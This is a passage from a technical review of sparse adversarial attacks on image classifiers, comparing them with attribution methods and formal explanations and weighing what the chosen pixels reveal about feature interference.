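Rozner and Shain looked for groupings that linguists already expected, so their results are evidence of useful sharing, not interference. One could use the same procedure to look for interference in an image classifier by teaching the classifier a wrong label for a single picture of a truck and recording which unrelated classes change. One could then test whether sparse attacks on new pictures of trucks exploit features of those classes.

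## Do sparse attacks and attribution methods pick the same inputs?

People usually use attribution methods to find out which parts of a photograph a classifier relied on. These methods often don't give their highest scores to the pixels that a sparse attack changes, mainly because they divide up the credit for the answer the network gave, while a sparse attack searches for the fewest changes that would produce a different answer. The attack would add little if the two always picked the same pixels.

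### What the common methods calculate

Let $m$ be the output of interest, such as one class's score minus another's, and let $x_i$ be the value of input $i$.

The plain gradient, $\partial m/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the output would change if input $i$ changed slightly. It does not account for how far the input can move.

Gradient times input multiplies this rate by $x_i$. If the output is a weighted sum, the product is the amount the input adds to that sum. An input of zero always scores zero, however large its weight.

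Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, compares the picture with a baseline $b$, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the picture:

$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t\,(x-b)\big)\,dt.$$

The scores of all inputs add up to the output for the picture minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

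Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the output when the inputs in the set $S$ keep their values and the others take baseline values, or the average output when the others vary. The score of input $i$ is the amount it adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the inputs could join:

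$$\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

These scores are also complete. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the scores.

Grad-CAM scores regions of an image, so it can't single out the few pixels that a sparse attack changes. It takes the activation maps of a late convolutional layer, weights each map by its average gradient for the chosen class, adds them up and keeps the positive part. In a typical ResNet, these maps have 7 × 7 positions for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each position covers a block of 1,024 pixels.

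### What they select in the five-feature network

In the pentagon network described earlier, only input 1 is on, and the smallest attack towards class 2 raises input 3. The table compares the methods on the class 1 score minus the class 2 score, which is 0.691. Grad-CAM does not apply because the network has no regions.

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
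| Plain gradient | 0.691 | −0.691 | −1.118 | 0 | 1.118 |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of 0 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of 0.5 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.559 | 0 | −0.559 |
| Most that changing the input can take off the score difference | 0.691 | 0.691 | 1.118 | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline of zero, input 1 gets all the credit. This fairly explains why the difference is 0.691, since it would be zero without input 1. But the input that could most easily change the answer gets no credit, because it is absent and so has contributed nothing.

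The plain gradient does pick out input 3, but it gives input 5 a score of the same size. An attacker would have to push input 5 below zero, which is outside the legal range.

With a baseline of 0.5, input 3 ranks first, because its absence favours class 1 over class 2 compared with a half-active input 3. The last row shows the attack's own ranking. Gradient times the difference from the baseline would give the same ranking if each input's baseline were its most damaging legal value. So in a linear network the sparse attack amounts to an attribution with a worst-case baseline, and much of its disagreement with the usual methods comes from using different baselines. SHAP commonly uses typical data as the baseline. If each feature were on 5% of the time, with an average strength of 0.5 when on, input 1 would score 0.674 and input 3 only 0.028.

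Any attack that adds something new to a picture would produce this disagreement, so it is not by itself a sign of interference. Here the attack uses an unrelated input, and the zero-baseline methods give that input no credit. They also give no credit to antler-shaped pixels in a photograph without antlers, even though such pixels are direct evidence for "deer".

### How well do gradients predict the effect of changing a pixel?

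In a linear network, the gradient exactly predicts the effect of any change to the input. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures how well it does so in real classifiers. The researchers ran a sparse search on each network and paused it before steps 100 and 1,000. At each pause, they took images that the search had not yet caused the network to misclassify and tested changes to one pixel at a time. They set each unperturbed pixel to the extreme colour indicated by the gradient and removed each perturbed pixel from the perturbation. They then compared the true changes in the margin with the gradient's predictions. The table gives the correlations before step 1,000.

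| Networks | Adding a pixel: size of effect | Adding a pixel: ranking | Removing a pixel: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, nine networks hardened against dense attacks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, two networks trained against Sparse-PGD | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |
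| ImageNet, four hardened networks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

The best correlation for adding a pixel is 0.28, so the predictions account for only about 8% of the variation in the true effects. On ImageNet, they account for almost none of the variation in the hardened networks, and in the ordinary network they tend to get the direction of the effect wrong. The predictions can be least accurate for the pixels they rank highest. On one hardened ImageNet network, the top 0.1% of candidates were predicted to lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.020.

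The ranking of pixels to remove is much more reliable on ImageNet. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between a pixel's current and original colours, which makes it a form of gradient times input with the original picture as the baseline.

All of these measurements come from partly attacked pictures that had survived the search so far. Heat maps usually describe untouched photographs, where the correlations could be higher. The same paper provides some indirect evidence on those through its tests of GreedyPixel, an attack that ranks pixels by their gradients on the original picture and never revises the ranking. When GreedyPixel could change only the top 20 pixels, between 48% and 69% of images survived on the nine hardened CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 5% to 14% for the ensemble of attacks. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with five pixels, 61% survived GreedyPixel and 6% survived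 the ensemble. GreedyPixel may have failed on some pictures because it chose poor colours, but for many pictures a better set of the same number of pixels clearly exists.

A local slope can be a poor guide to a change from black to white. Suppose the margin depends on one pixel's brightness $u$ as

$$m(u) = 0.5 - 2u + 4\max(0,\,u-0.2).$$

At $u = 0$ the slope is −2, so extrapolating from the gradient suggests that turning the pixel white will lower the margin from 0.5 to −1.5 and fool the network. But a ReLU unit switches on at $u = 0.2$, and the margin then rises to 1.7 at $u = 1$. The gradient can also miss a change that would fool the network. If the margin were $0.5 - 3\max(0,\,u-0.5)$, the slope at $u = 0$ would be zero and a gradient heat map would show nothing at that pixel, yet turning it white would lower the margin to −1.

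The error bound given earlier, $\lambda C/2$, assumes the largest possible change to a pixel. For a change of length $\|v\|$, the bound is $\lambda\|v\|^2/2$, where $\lambda$ again limits how fast the gradient can change. If a dense attack moves each colour of a pixel by 2 out of 255, the bound for that pixel is about 16,000 times smaller than if a sparse attack moves each colour across the whole range. Gradient maps are therefore a more natural guide to dense attacks than to sparse ones.

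Integrated gradients avoids part of the problem because it averages the gradient over the whole path from a baseline to the input. If the baseline were the original picture and the input were the attacked picture, the scores would add up exactly to the attack's effect on the margin, and only the changed pixels could have nonzero scores. These scores would be better for comparing the pixels in a finished perturbation than a heat map of the original photograph.

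### Sufficient sets and change sets

A heat map assigns scores to inputs, while a sparse attack returns a set of inputs, so the two are awkward to compare. Researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic treat both explanations and attacks as sets, and they have found an exact relation between them.

A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the network's answer, whatever legal values the other inputs take. A set is a change set if some choice of new values for its members changes the answer. A set of either kind is irreducible if removing any one member leaves a set that is no longer of that kind. The inputs that a minimal perturbation changes form an irreducible change set, at least if every change of answer counts as an error.

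Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the irreducible sufficient sets are exactly the irreducible sets that share an input with every irreducible change set. The same holds with the two kinds of set swapped. A sufficient set and a change set must share an input because otherwise one could make the change while keeping the sufficient set fixed, and the answer would have to both change and stay the same.

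In a majority vote of three inputs that all equal 1, any two inputs guarantee the result, so the irreducible sufficient sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Changing the result requires switching two inputs, so the irreducible change sets are the same three pairs. Any two of these pairs share an input, as the theorem requires.

Now suppose an attack finds only the change set {1, 2}. Every sufficient set must then contain input 1 or input 2, but the irreducible sets that do so are {1} and {2}, and neither is sufficient. After a second attack finds {1, 3}, the candidates are {1} and {2, 3}, and only {2, 3} is sufficient. Getting the correct list of irreducible sufficient sets requires all three change sets. Shapley values with a zero baseline give each voter one third, which reflects a symmetry that a single attack does not show.

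If ties count as no change, the five-feature network has four irreducible change sets: {3}, {4}, {1, 2} and {1, 5}. The irreducible sufficient sets are therefore {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. Both contain inputs 3 and 4, which are off. The second omits input 1, which received all the credit from the zero-baseline methods. If the other four inputs stay off, the network outputs class 1 for any positive value of input 1.

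*Towards Formal XAI* (2022) points out that if a change set has only one member, every sufficient set must contain that member. A successful one-pixel attack therefore proves that any set of pixels that guarantees the network's answer includes that pixel. Change sets with no inputs in common give a lower bound on the size of a sufficient set. If attacks find ten such change sets in a photograph, any sufficient set must contain at least ten pixels.

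### Why attacks cannot make full use of the relation

A sparse attack normally returns only one of what may be exponentially many change sets. Even with the complete list, finding the smallest set that intersects them all is NP-hard, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice. An attack's output may also contain unnecessary pixels, which weakens the conclusion, because knowing that a sufficient set contains at least one of 20 pixels is less informative than knowing that it contains at least one of three.

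The theorem also covers only untargeted changes. Suppose we had every irreducible set of pixels that could change the network's output from "dog" to "cat". Fixing at least one pixel from each set would prevent the network from outputting "cat", but it could still output "lorry".

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proved a global version of the relation, for combinations of input values that determine the network's answer in any picture that contains them. The researchers demonstrated it with complete lists for small networks that tell a handwritten 5 from a 6. To keep the lists manageable, they made every pixel black or white and let only a small patch vary.

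In the picture of a 5, the patch had 20 pixels. Keeping any one of them black guaranteed the answer "5", so the only way to get a "6" was to turn all 20 white. A perfect sparse attack within the patch would therefore select all 20. The size of a minimal perturbation can depend more on in how many places the network can find the same evidence than on how much each pixel matters.

Limiting the changes makes the problem easier. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves that the relation also holds when only changes within a given distance count. For example, if an attacker can change only one input of the five-feature network, the change sets are {3} and {4}, and fixing inputs 3 and 4 is enough to block the attack. For one-pixel changes to small pictures, the verifiers described earlier could find every change set. When more pixels can change, there are soon too many sets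 to check.

### Is a counterfactual explanation an adversarial perturbation?

The theorem's change sets include changes after which the network's new answer is correct. In the five-feature network, changing inputs 1 and 2 makes the network answer "class 2" only if input 2 becomes the larger of the two, and then class 2 is the right answer. Such a change is a counterfactual explanation but not an adversarial perturbation. The standard example of a counterfactual explanation is telling a rejected loan applicant that the bank's model would have approved the loan if their income had been higher.

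Counterfactual explanations and adversarial perturbations can come from the same calculation. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), by Freiesleben, writes it as

$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'),\, y_{\text{des}}\big),$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the new one and $y_{\text{des}}$ the desired answer. The first term keeps the change small, the second pulls the network towards that answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If $d$ counts changed inputs, this is a targeted sparse attack. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues (2019), in *EMAP*, accordingly offer a minimal adversarial perturbation as the explanation itself.

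Freiesleben argues that adversarial perturbations and counterfactual explanations differ in two ways. An adversarial perturbation has to make the network wrong, while a counterfactual explanation does not. A counterfactual should also be as close to the original input as possible, whereas an attacker may accept any change that is small enough. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022) stress the similarities in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They prove limits on how far apart the solutions of several popular methods from the two fields can be, and identify conditions under which the solutions coincide.

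These positions are compatible because Pawelczyk and colleagues compare algorithms, while Freiesleben's first criterion depends on the correct answer, a fact about the world. The formula above has no term for that answer, so the calculation cannot distinguish a mistake from a justified change in output.

Anyone looking for interference needs to know whether the network's new answer is wrong. In the five-feature network, raising input 3 and swapping the values of inputs 1 and 2 both produce the answer "class 2", but only raising input 3 exploits overlapping directions to cause an error. With photographs, a person has to look at the changed picture to judge whether the new answer is wrong.

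### How much do the selected inputs overlap in practice?

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues measured the overlap directly. Their classifier, an ensemble of 100 decision trees rather than a neural network, distinguished real MNIST digits from fakes made by an image generator. For each of 100 pictures, they combined the 100 smallest change sets they had found, which together covered an average of about 60 of the 784 pixels. They compared these pixels with the same number of pixels with the largest SHAP scores and found an average overlap of 40%.

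Two random selections of 60 pixels from the whole image would share about 8% of their pixels, so an overlap of 40% is well above chance. The 8% baseline is too low, though, because many MNIST pixels are black in nearly every picture and neither method has much reason to select them. If only 300 pixels were likely to be selected, chance alone would give 20%. An overlap of 40% also means that more than half of the top SHAP pixels are outside the smallest change sets.

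In one picture of a real 6, both SHAP and the classifier's own measure of importance highlighted pixels at the edge, without making it clear why they mattered. Many of these pixels were change sets on their own, so altering just one of them changed the answer from "real" to "fake". The image generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edges, and the classifier had learned to associate them with fakes. The attack and the attribution methods agreed on these pixels because both reflected this spurious correlation.

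Heshmati and colleagues used a score like Xu and colleagues' interpretability score, but with the older JSMA attack's gradient map instead of class activation maps. Their attack on groups of pixels scored higher than the one from *Structured Adversarial Attack* on every network they compared. They take this as a sign that their attack targets pixels that matter more to the network's decision.

The comparison between the attacks may be fair, but a high score is weak evidence that attacks and attributions independently pick the same inputs. The map and the attacks both use gradients of the same network, so some overlap is expected. As with Xu and colleagues' score, a large marked area also raises the result by chance.

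### Can attribution scores miss the inputs that matter?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, proved that, across all possible attacks, the inputs that appear in some irreducible change set are exactly those that appear in some irreducible sufficient set. They call all other inputs irrelevant, since these can neither help to guarantee the answer nor be needed to change it. Shapley values can give an irrelevant input a larger score than a relevant one, and can give a relevant input a score of zero.

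One of their examples has three inputs, each 0 or 1. If input 1 is 1, the answer is always class 1. If it is 0, the other two inputs decide between classes 0, 2 and 3. For the input (1, 0, 0), only input 1 is relevant. Yet the Shapley values, which they compute by averaging the class number over all possible input values, are −0.04 for input 1, −0.17 for input 2 and −0.29 for input 3.

This example is less damaging than it looks because it treats the class numbers as quantities. If we instead explain an output that is 1 for class 1 and 0 for any other class, input 1 gets a score of 0.5 and the other two inputs get zero. But Huang and Marques-Silva's earlier counterexamples used classifiers with only two classes, 0 and 1, so they do not depend on numbering several classes.

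A later paper, *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025), builds attribution scores from attacks. It scores an input by how many irreducible changes are ruled out when that input is held fixed. Its running example has three inputs and seven such changes. One alters inputs 1 and 2, four alter inputs 1 and 3, and two alter inputs 2 and 3. Holding input 1 fixed rules out five of the seven, input 2 three, and input 3 six. The Shapley version splits the credit for each change equally between the inputs it alters, so the scores for inputs 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 6.

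This combines the strengths of both approaches, because every score refers to changes that alter the answer and the result doesn't depend on any single attack. It can be efficient for decision trees, but for an image classifier it would require all the irreducible change sets, which no attack can supply.

Attacks can also be used to evaluate existing heat maps. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh et al., 2021) uses two attacks to test the inputs that an attribution method ranks highest. If the ranking is good, an attack that changes only those inputs should succeed with a small perturbation, while an attack that leaves them unchanged should need a large one.

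In the five-feature network, gradient times input ranks input 1 first and fails both tests, because changing only input 1 never alters the answer and holding it fixed does not prevent an attacker from raising input 3. A ranking with input 3 first passes the first test but fails the second, because raising input 4 works just as well. Grading rankings by attack favours those that resemble attacks, so using these grades as evidence that attributions and attacks agree would be circular.

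*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, attribution methods that are complete and linear can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output would respond to a change in an input. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

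An example with a single input shows the problem. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. The functions $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = 4x - 3x^2$ both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But raising the input slightly above 1 would increase the first function and decrease the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then testing it by running the model on suitable inputs. A sparse attack is such a test of whether changing a few inputs can alter the answer, but it does not test whether two features share a direction.

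## How reliable is the set of chosen inputs as evidence?

Suppose a sparse attack changes five pixels of a photograph, and a researcher concludes from them that two concepts share a direction in the network's internal representations. The conclusion could be wrong because the attack worked for some other reason. It could also be fragile, because repeating the search on the same network or another one might turn up five different pixels that suggest a different pair of concepts.

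### Small perturbations without shared representations

A network can be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations without superposition. For example, a network might average the brightness of a 100-pixel greyscale photograph and output "day" if the average is above 0.5 and "night" otherwise. It represents one feature in one dimension. If a daytime photograph has an average of 0.505, turning any pixel brighter than 0.5 black changes the output to "night", because it lowers the average by more than 0.005. If 60 pixels are that bright, the photograph has 60 different minimal perturbations, all of which work by lowering the average below 0.5.

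The network compresses 100 pixels into one dimension, but this isn't superposition as Stevinson and colleagues define it. Their definition also requires that the strength of each feature can be approximately recovered from the layer, and 100 brightness values can't be recovered from their average.

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) argues that we should expect small perturbations in networks of any depth. It starts with 20 flat boundaries that divide the input space into about a million regions. Each boundary corresponds to a weighted sum of the inputs. To move from one region to another, it is enough to push all 20 sums in the required directions, which form one of 2²⁰ (about 1.05 million) combinations of up and down. Changing two given inputs can produce only 40 of these combinations, but 250 inputs contain 31,125 pairs,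 which gives about 1.2 million chances to produce the required one. With random weights, the pairs covered about 35% of the combinations at 250 inputs, and coverage rose quickly towards 100% with more inputs. Because the weights are random, a pair that works does so by chance, as one of many that could have, and is not evidence about concepts.

For deep networks the argument is different. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, each class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Choose any $m$ inputs, where $m$ is the number of classes, and freeze the rest. A small change $d$ to the chosen inputs then changes the scores by

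$$\Delta s = M d,$$

where $M$ is an $m \times m$ matrix. If $M$ is invertible, an attacker can produce any small change in the scores by setting $d = M^{-1}\Delta s$.

The attacker next takes a picture of the target class, gradually blends the original photograph into it, and records the scores along the way, which gives a path of scores that the network can produce. The attacker then follows the same path by changing only the $m$ chosen inputs, recalculating $M$ whenever a ReLU unit switches on or off. At the end, the altered photograph has exactly the same scores as the picture of the target class. The number of steps doesn't affect the L0 size, which counts an input once however often it changes.

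The attacker can get stuck if crossing a ReLU boundary changes $M$ so that the next step leads back across it. One extra input usually lets the attacker continue, so the estimate becomes $m + 1$. Shamir and colleagues tested this on a small MNIST network, using the 11 pixels whose brightness varied most in the training images. By changing only these pixels, they made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits, although many runs got stuck. With 10 pixels, their method failed.

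The argument assumes exact arithmetic, invertible matrices and inputs that can take any value. The last assumption matters most because pixel values have a limited range. When Lin and colleagues ran targeted attacks within that range, they had to change an average of 69 colour values on CIFAR-10 and 136 on ImageNet, compared with the 11 and 1,001 expected from the argument. The limited range and imperfect search probably explain much of the excess on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the attack needs far fewer changes than expected because it only has to make the target's score the highest, not match all 1,000 scores.

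The argument predicts the sizes of perturbations poorly, but it explains why small ones need no special cause. It doesn't depend on the angles between features. It also doesn't show whether the network's new answer is wrong. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, a network with enough dimensions changes its answer only when the correct answer changes too. But changing a few pixels in a photograph rarely changes the correct answer, so almost any sparse change that alters the network's answer counts as adversarial.

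The argument also allows the attacker to choose the inputs arbitrarily, which makes them hard to interpret. An MNIST picture contains about 1.6 × 10²⁴ sets of 11 pixels. Shamir and colleagues tested only one, so it is unclear how many would work in practice. But that set worked for all nine target digits, so the positions of its pixels carried no information about which digit the attacker wanted, and only the new brightness values did.

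### Fragile patterns and quirks of one network

The view that attacks exploit predictive but brittle patterns in the data comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers use a dense attack to make a network classify a picture of a dog as "cat", for example, and then label the altered picture "cat". They train a new network only on such pictures, so nearly every label in its training set looks wrong.

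*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10. With randomly chosen target classes, the new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test pictures correctly, against 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the target was always the next class on the list, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 33.4%. The perturbations must therefore contain something that helps to recognise real cats, and a network could use it even if all its features were at right angles to each other.

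*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* defends the interference account by suggesting that attacks activate interfering combinations of useful circuits, from which a new network can learn. That may be right, but it would mean that the perturbations contain useful material, so the experiment can't separate the two accounts. Stevinson and colleagues attribute the brittleness to the network instead of the data. In their view, the same feature could be robust if its direction is at right angles to those that matter for the decision, and brittle if it overlaps with them.

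Choosing between these accounts would require changing the overlaps while keeping the data the same. Stevinson and colleagues did this in toy networks, and the attacks disappeared. In their CIFAR-10 transformers, reducing the overlaps at the last layer hardly reduced vulnerability. Both results are consistent with their view that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird (2021)* proposes that many brittle patterns are small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a sparse attack that draws something like a whisker would add direct evidence for "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features (2023)* questions whether brittle patterns are useful features at all, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

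Crawford and colleagues also identify attacks that seem to exploit only a quirk of one trained network, not a pattern in the data. To find them, they train four more networks with the same design and data but different random starts, and measure how much the attack changes the average output of these networks. They divide this change by the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A ratio near 0 means that the attack has little effect on the other networks' average output.

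The smallest perturbations were the most likely to be quirks. When the attack could change each colour value by at most 1 out of 255, the ratio was below 0.10 for 64% of successful attacks. The share fell to 40% with a limit of 3, 15% with a limit of 5 and 0.2% with a limit of 8. These attacks were dense, and nobody seems to have made the same measurement for sparse ones. If the same pattern holds for L0 size, searching for the smallest perturbation favours quirks over anything the network learned about the world.

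A quirk of one network could still involve interference. The interference weights in the toy networks of Olah and colleagues differed from one training run to the next, so an attack that exploited them would also leave other networks unaffected. Testing an attack on other networks can therefore distinguish what is peculiar to one network from what several share, but it can't identify the mechanism.

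Another check, which takes less computation, is to transform the attacked picture and see whether the wrong label remains. Crawford and colleagues did this with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Pictures altered by ordinary dense attacks kept their wrong label 95% of the time. When the attacks were designed to leave other networks unaffected, only 4% of the pictures kept it, and 86% returned to the correct label. The same check would be easy to run on a sparse attack. In a similar test, Vargas and Su moved successful one-pixel changes to a neighbouring position, and the changes then failed about two thirds of the time. That hints that the attacks depend on quirks of the network, though moving one pixel within a picture is not the same as moving the whole picture.

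Training can reduce quirks too. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. With it, the share of apparent quirks among the weakest attacks fell from 64% to 28%, while the perturbation needed to exploit shared patterns stayed the same size. A network trained this way might be a better starting point for interpreting sparse attacks.

### Would another search choose the same inputs?

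The day-and-night network has 60 equally small perturbations, and real networks have ties too. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks (2018)* uses a software-testing technique that treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that produce a given result. For each MNIST picture, it checked each of the 784 pixels to see whether changing that pixel alone could change the network's answer. It considered only changes that don't switch any neuron on or off. The network is linear under those changes, which makes the calculation manageable, but the method misses any attack that switches a neuron.

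The study then searched for pairs among the 5% of pixels it ranked as most important, or about 39 pixels. Many of the successful pairs included a pixel that was sufficient alone, so the second pixel was unnecessary. In the others, neither pixel was sufficient alone, so both were necessary. An attack that stops at the first sufficient pixel would never find these pairs.

A search that starts from random pixels can end with a different set of pixels each time. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the success rate of Gradient-guided Random Search on ImageNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points over three random starts, but the runs may still have succeeded on different pictures. With an earlier version of the attack on CIFAR-10, two runs of 10,000 steps from different starts together did better than one run of 23,000 steps in 9 of 13 settings. Across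 those 13 settings, the final version fooled the networks on 455 pictures that the standard ensemble missed, while the ensemble fooled them on 263 that the final version missed.

These figures describe which pictures an attack can make the network misclassify. No study of sparse attacks covered here reports how much the chosen pixels overlap from run to run, although this would be easy to measure. Two random sets of 20 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture share 0.39 pixels on average, so an overlap of five or six would be far above chance. A fairer baseline would draw the random sets only from pixels with room to change.

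Even then, a low overlap between the sets of chosen pixels would be ambiguous. Two attacks on the day-and-night network would choose the same pixel only once in 60 times, though both exploit average brightness. Conversely, two runs might always choose the same pixel because it is the only one whose value can change enough. Comparing how changes to the chosen pixels affect the network's activations would be more informative. If 50 different sets of pixels all shift a layer's activations in the same direction, that direction is a more stable finding than any of the sets.

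### What does transfer between networks show?

If a perturbation made for one network also fools another, that does not necessarily mean both networks share the same weakness. Lin and colleagues made sparse attacks on two ImageNet classifiers and tested them on four. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Network used to make the attack | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
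|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 63.3 | 55.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 99.9 | 89.9 |

VGG-16 and VGG-19 have nearly the same design, so it isn't surprising that attacks made on VGG-19 almost always fool VGG-16 but fool ResNet-152 only 55% of the time. Attacks made on ResNet-101 fool VGG-19 86.3% of the time, but attacks made on VGG-19 fool ResNet-101 only 63.3% of the time. Shared weaknesses alone can't explain this difference, because they would apply in both directions. The rates must also depend on something else, such as how easily each network errs or how far an attack pushes an input beyond the first network's decision boundary.

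The method of attack also matters. Eight of the attacks that Lin and colleagues compared fooled VGG-19 itself on at least 87% of pictures, but their success on ResNet-101 ranged from 24.0% to 63.3%. The comparison has no control with random changes, which Modas and colleagues had found to fool ImageNet classifiers fairly often.

Changing the same pixel can even cause two networks to make the same mistake for different reasons. Suppose a second network answers "day" if at least five of the ten pixels in the top row are nearly white. In a photograph with exactly five such pixels and an average brightness of 0.505, turning one of the five black changes both networks' answers to "night", the first because the average brightness falls too low and the second because too little of the sky is bright.

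In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks transferred more often when the networks' features overlapped in similar ways. This shows that shared overlaps can produce transfer, but transfer in other networks may have a different cause, because patterns in the data would also produce it. A failure to transfer does not count against interference, because the overlaps may be specific to one network.

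If two networks chose the same wrong class, that would be somewhat better evidence than if both were merely wrong. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, changing four colour values to fool VGG-16 also makes VGG-19 classify a panda as a "mink", with 97.9% confidence. Their transfer rates don't show how often the second network gives the same wrong answer. Attacking each network separately and comparing the internal features that the two attacks use would provide better evidence still.

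### Inputs that no photograph contains

Sparse attacks often set pixels to extreme colours. Photographs hardly ever contain a single bright green pixel on a dog's ear, so training gives a network little reason to respond sensibly to one. Attacks based on interference should look unnatural, as Stevinson and colleagues point out, but so would attacks that exploit an irregular decision boundary far from the training data. Even if an attack exploits a real overlap, that overlap may play almost no part in how the network handles ordinary photographs.

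The same problem affects tools for inspecting a network's internal representations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, fitted to labelled pictures to detect a concept. Researchers can track its output during an attack. Suppose an attack changes "orange" to "banana", and a probe for long, curved shapes begins to respond in the late layers. This would support a claim about direction but not one about interference, because a long, curved shape is direct evidence for "banana". To test for interference, researchers would look for a response from a probe for something unrelated, such as printed text, when the picture contains no text.

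Such a response would still leave doubts, because the probe was trained on natural pictures and may respond to anything that accompanied text in them. Researchers also have to think of a concept before they can build a probe for it, and a probe cannot show whether the network uses the direction the probe reads.

Activation patching does test use. Researchers run the network on the attacked picture, replace some activations with those from the original picture, and let the rest of the network continue. Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, applied this to dense attacks on 256 ImageNet pictures in GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1. For each filter, they calculated

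$$\text{effect} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{attacked}}}{g_{\text{original}} - g_{\text{attacked}}},$$

where $g$ is the score of the original class minus the score of the target class. If $g$ is 10 for the original picture, −10 after the attack and −6 after patching, the effect is 0.2. The network still gives the wrong answer, but the patch has undone a fifth of the shift.

For each picture, one filter stood out, with an effect that averaged 0.20 above the mean for all filters. In the example shown, that mean was only 0.002. The significance test adds little, because it only checks whether the largest of thousands of effects is above zero, which would be true of pure noise. Nearly all the filters that stood out were in the second half of the network. Patching small groups of connected filters, most with two or three members, raised the average effect to 0.26.

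But the filter that stood out depended on the picture. Rathi and Yu found 184 different filters across the 256 pictures. They found 54 when they attacked one picture towards 256 target classes, and 87 when they attacked 256 pictures towards one target. A preliminary look revealed no obvious pattern in which pictures or classes relied on the same filter. So a single attack can have a fairly concentrated effect inside a network without revealing a general weakness.

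The study also doesn't establish whether the filters normally respond to something related to either class. Restoring a late filter that strongly supports the original class would help recover the original answer, however the attack suppressed it. To test for interference, one would restore filters for unrelated concepts and see whether the original answer returned.

### A test for one suspected overlap

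To build a convincing case, researchers could take a single photograph of a dog, choose "cat" as the target class, and run several sparse attacks from many random starts. For each success, they would restore changed pixels one at a time as long as the network still classified the image as "cat". This would give a collection of near-minimal sets in which every pixel is necessary.

They would also need a control made up of random changes that happen to succeed. They could set random pixels to random extreme colours and keep only the cases where the network answers "cat". Every successful change has to push the scores towards "cat", as the random-direction control in toy networks showed. If the near-minimal sets have the same internal effects as the random successes, those effects are not evidence of a special weakness. Random successes will be rare with five pixels, so the control may need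 larger sets, which would make the comparison less exact.

Before looking inside any attacked picture, the researchers would use the weights to make a prediction. Let $w_t$ and $w_s$ be the directions that read out "cat" and "dog", and let $v_A$ be the direction of an unrelated concept, say "piano". The overlap that matters is

$$q_A = v_A \cdot (w_t - w_s).$$

If $q_A$ is large, activating "piano" helps an attack from "dog" to "cat". Near-minimal sets should therefore activate "piano" more than random successes do, and more than they activate other unrelated concepts with small overlaps. The researchers must also check that pianos and cats don't tend to appear together in the training pictures, because a learned association would have the same effect.

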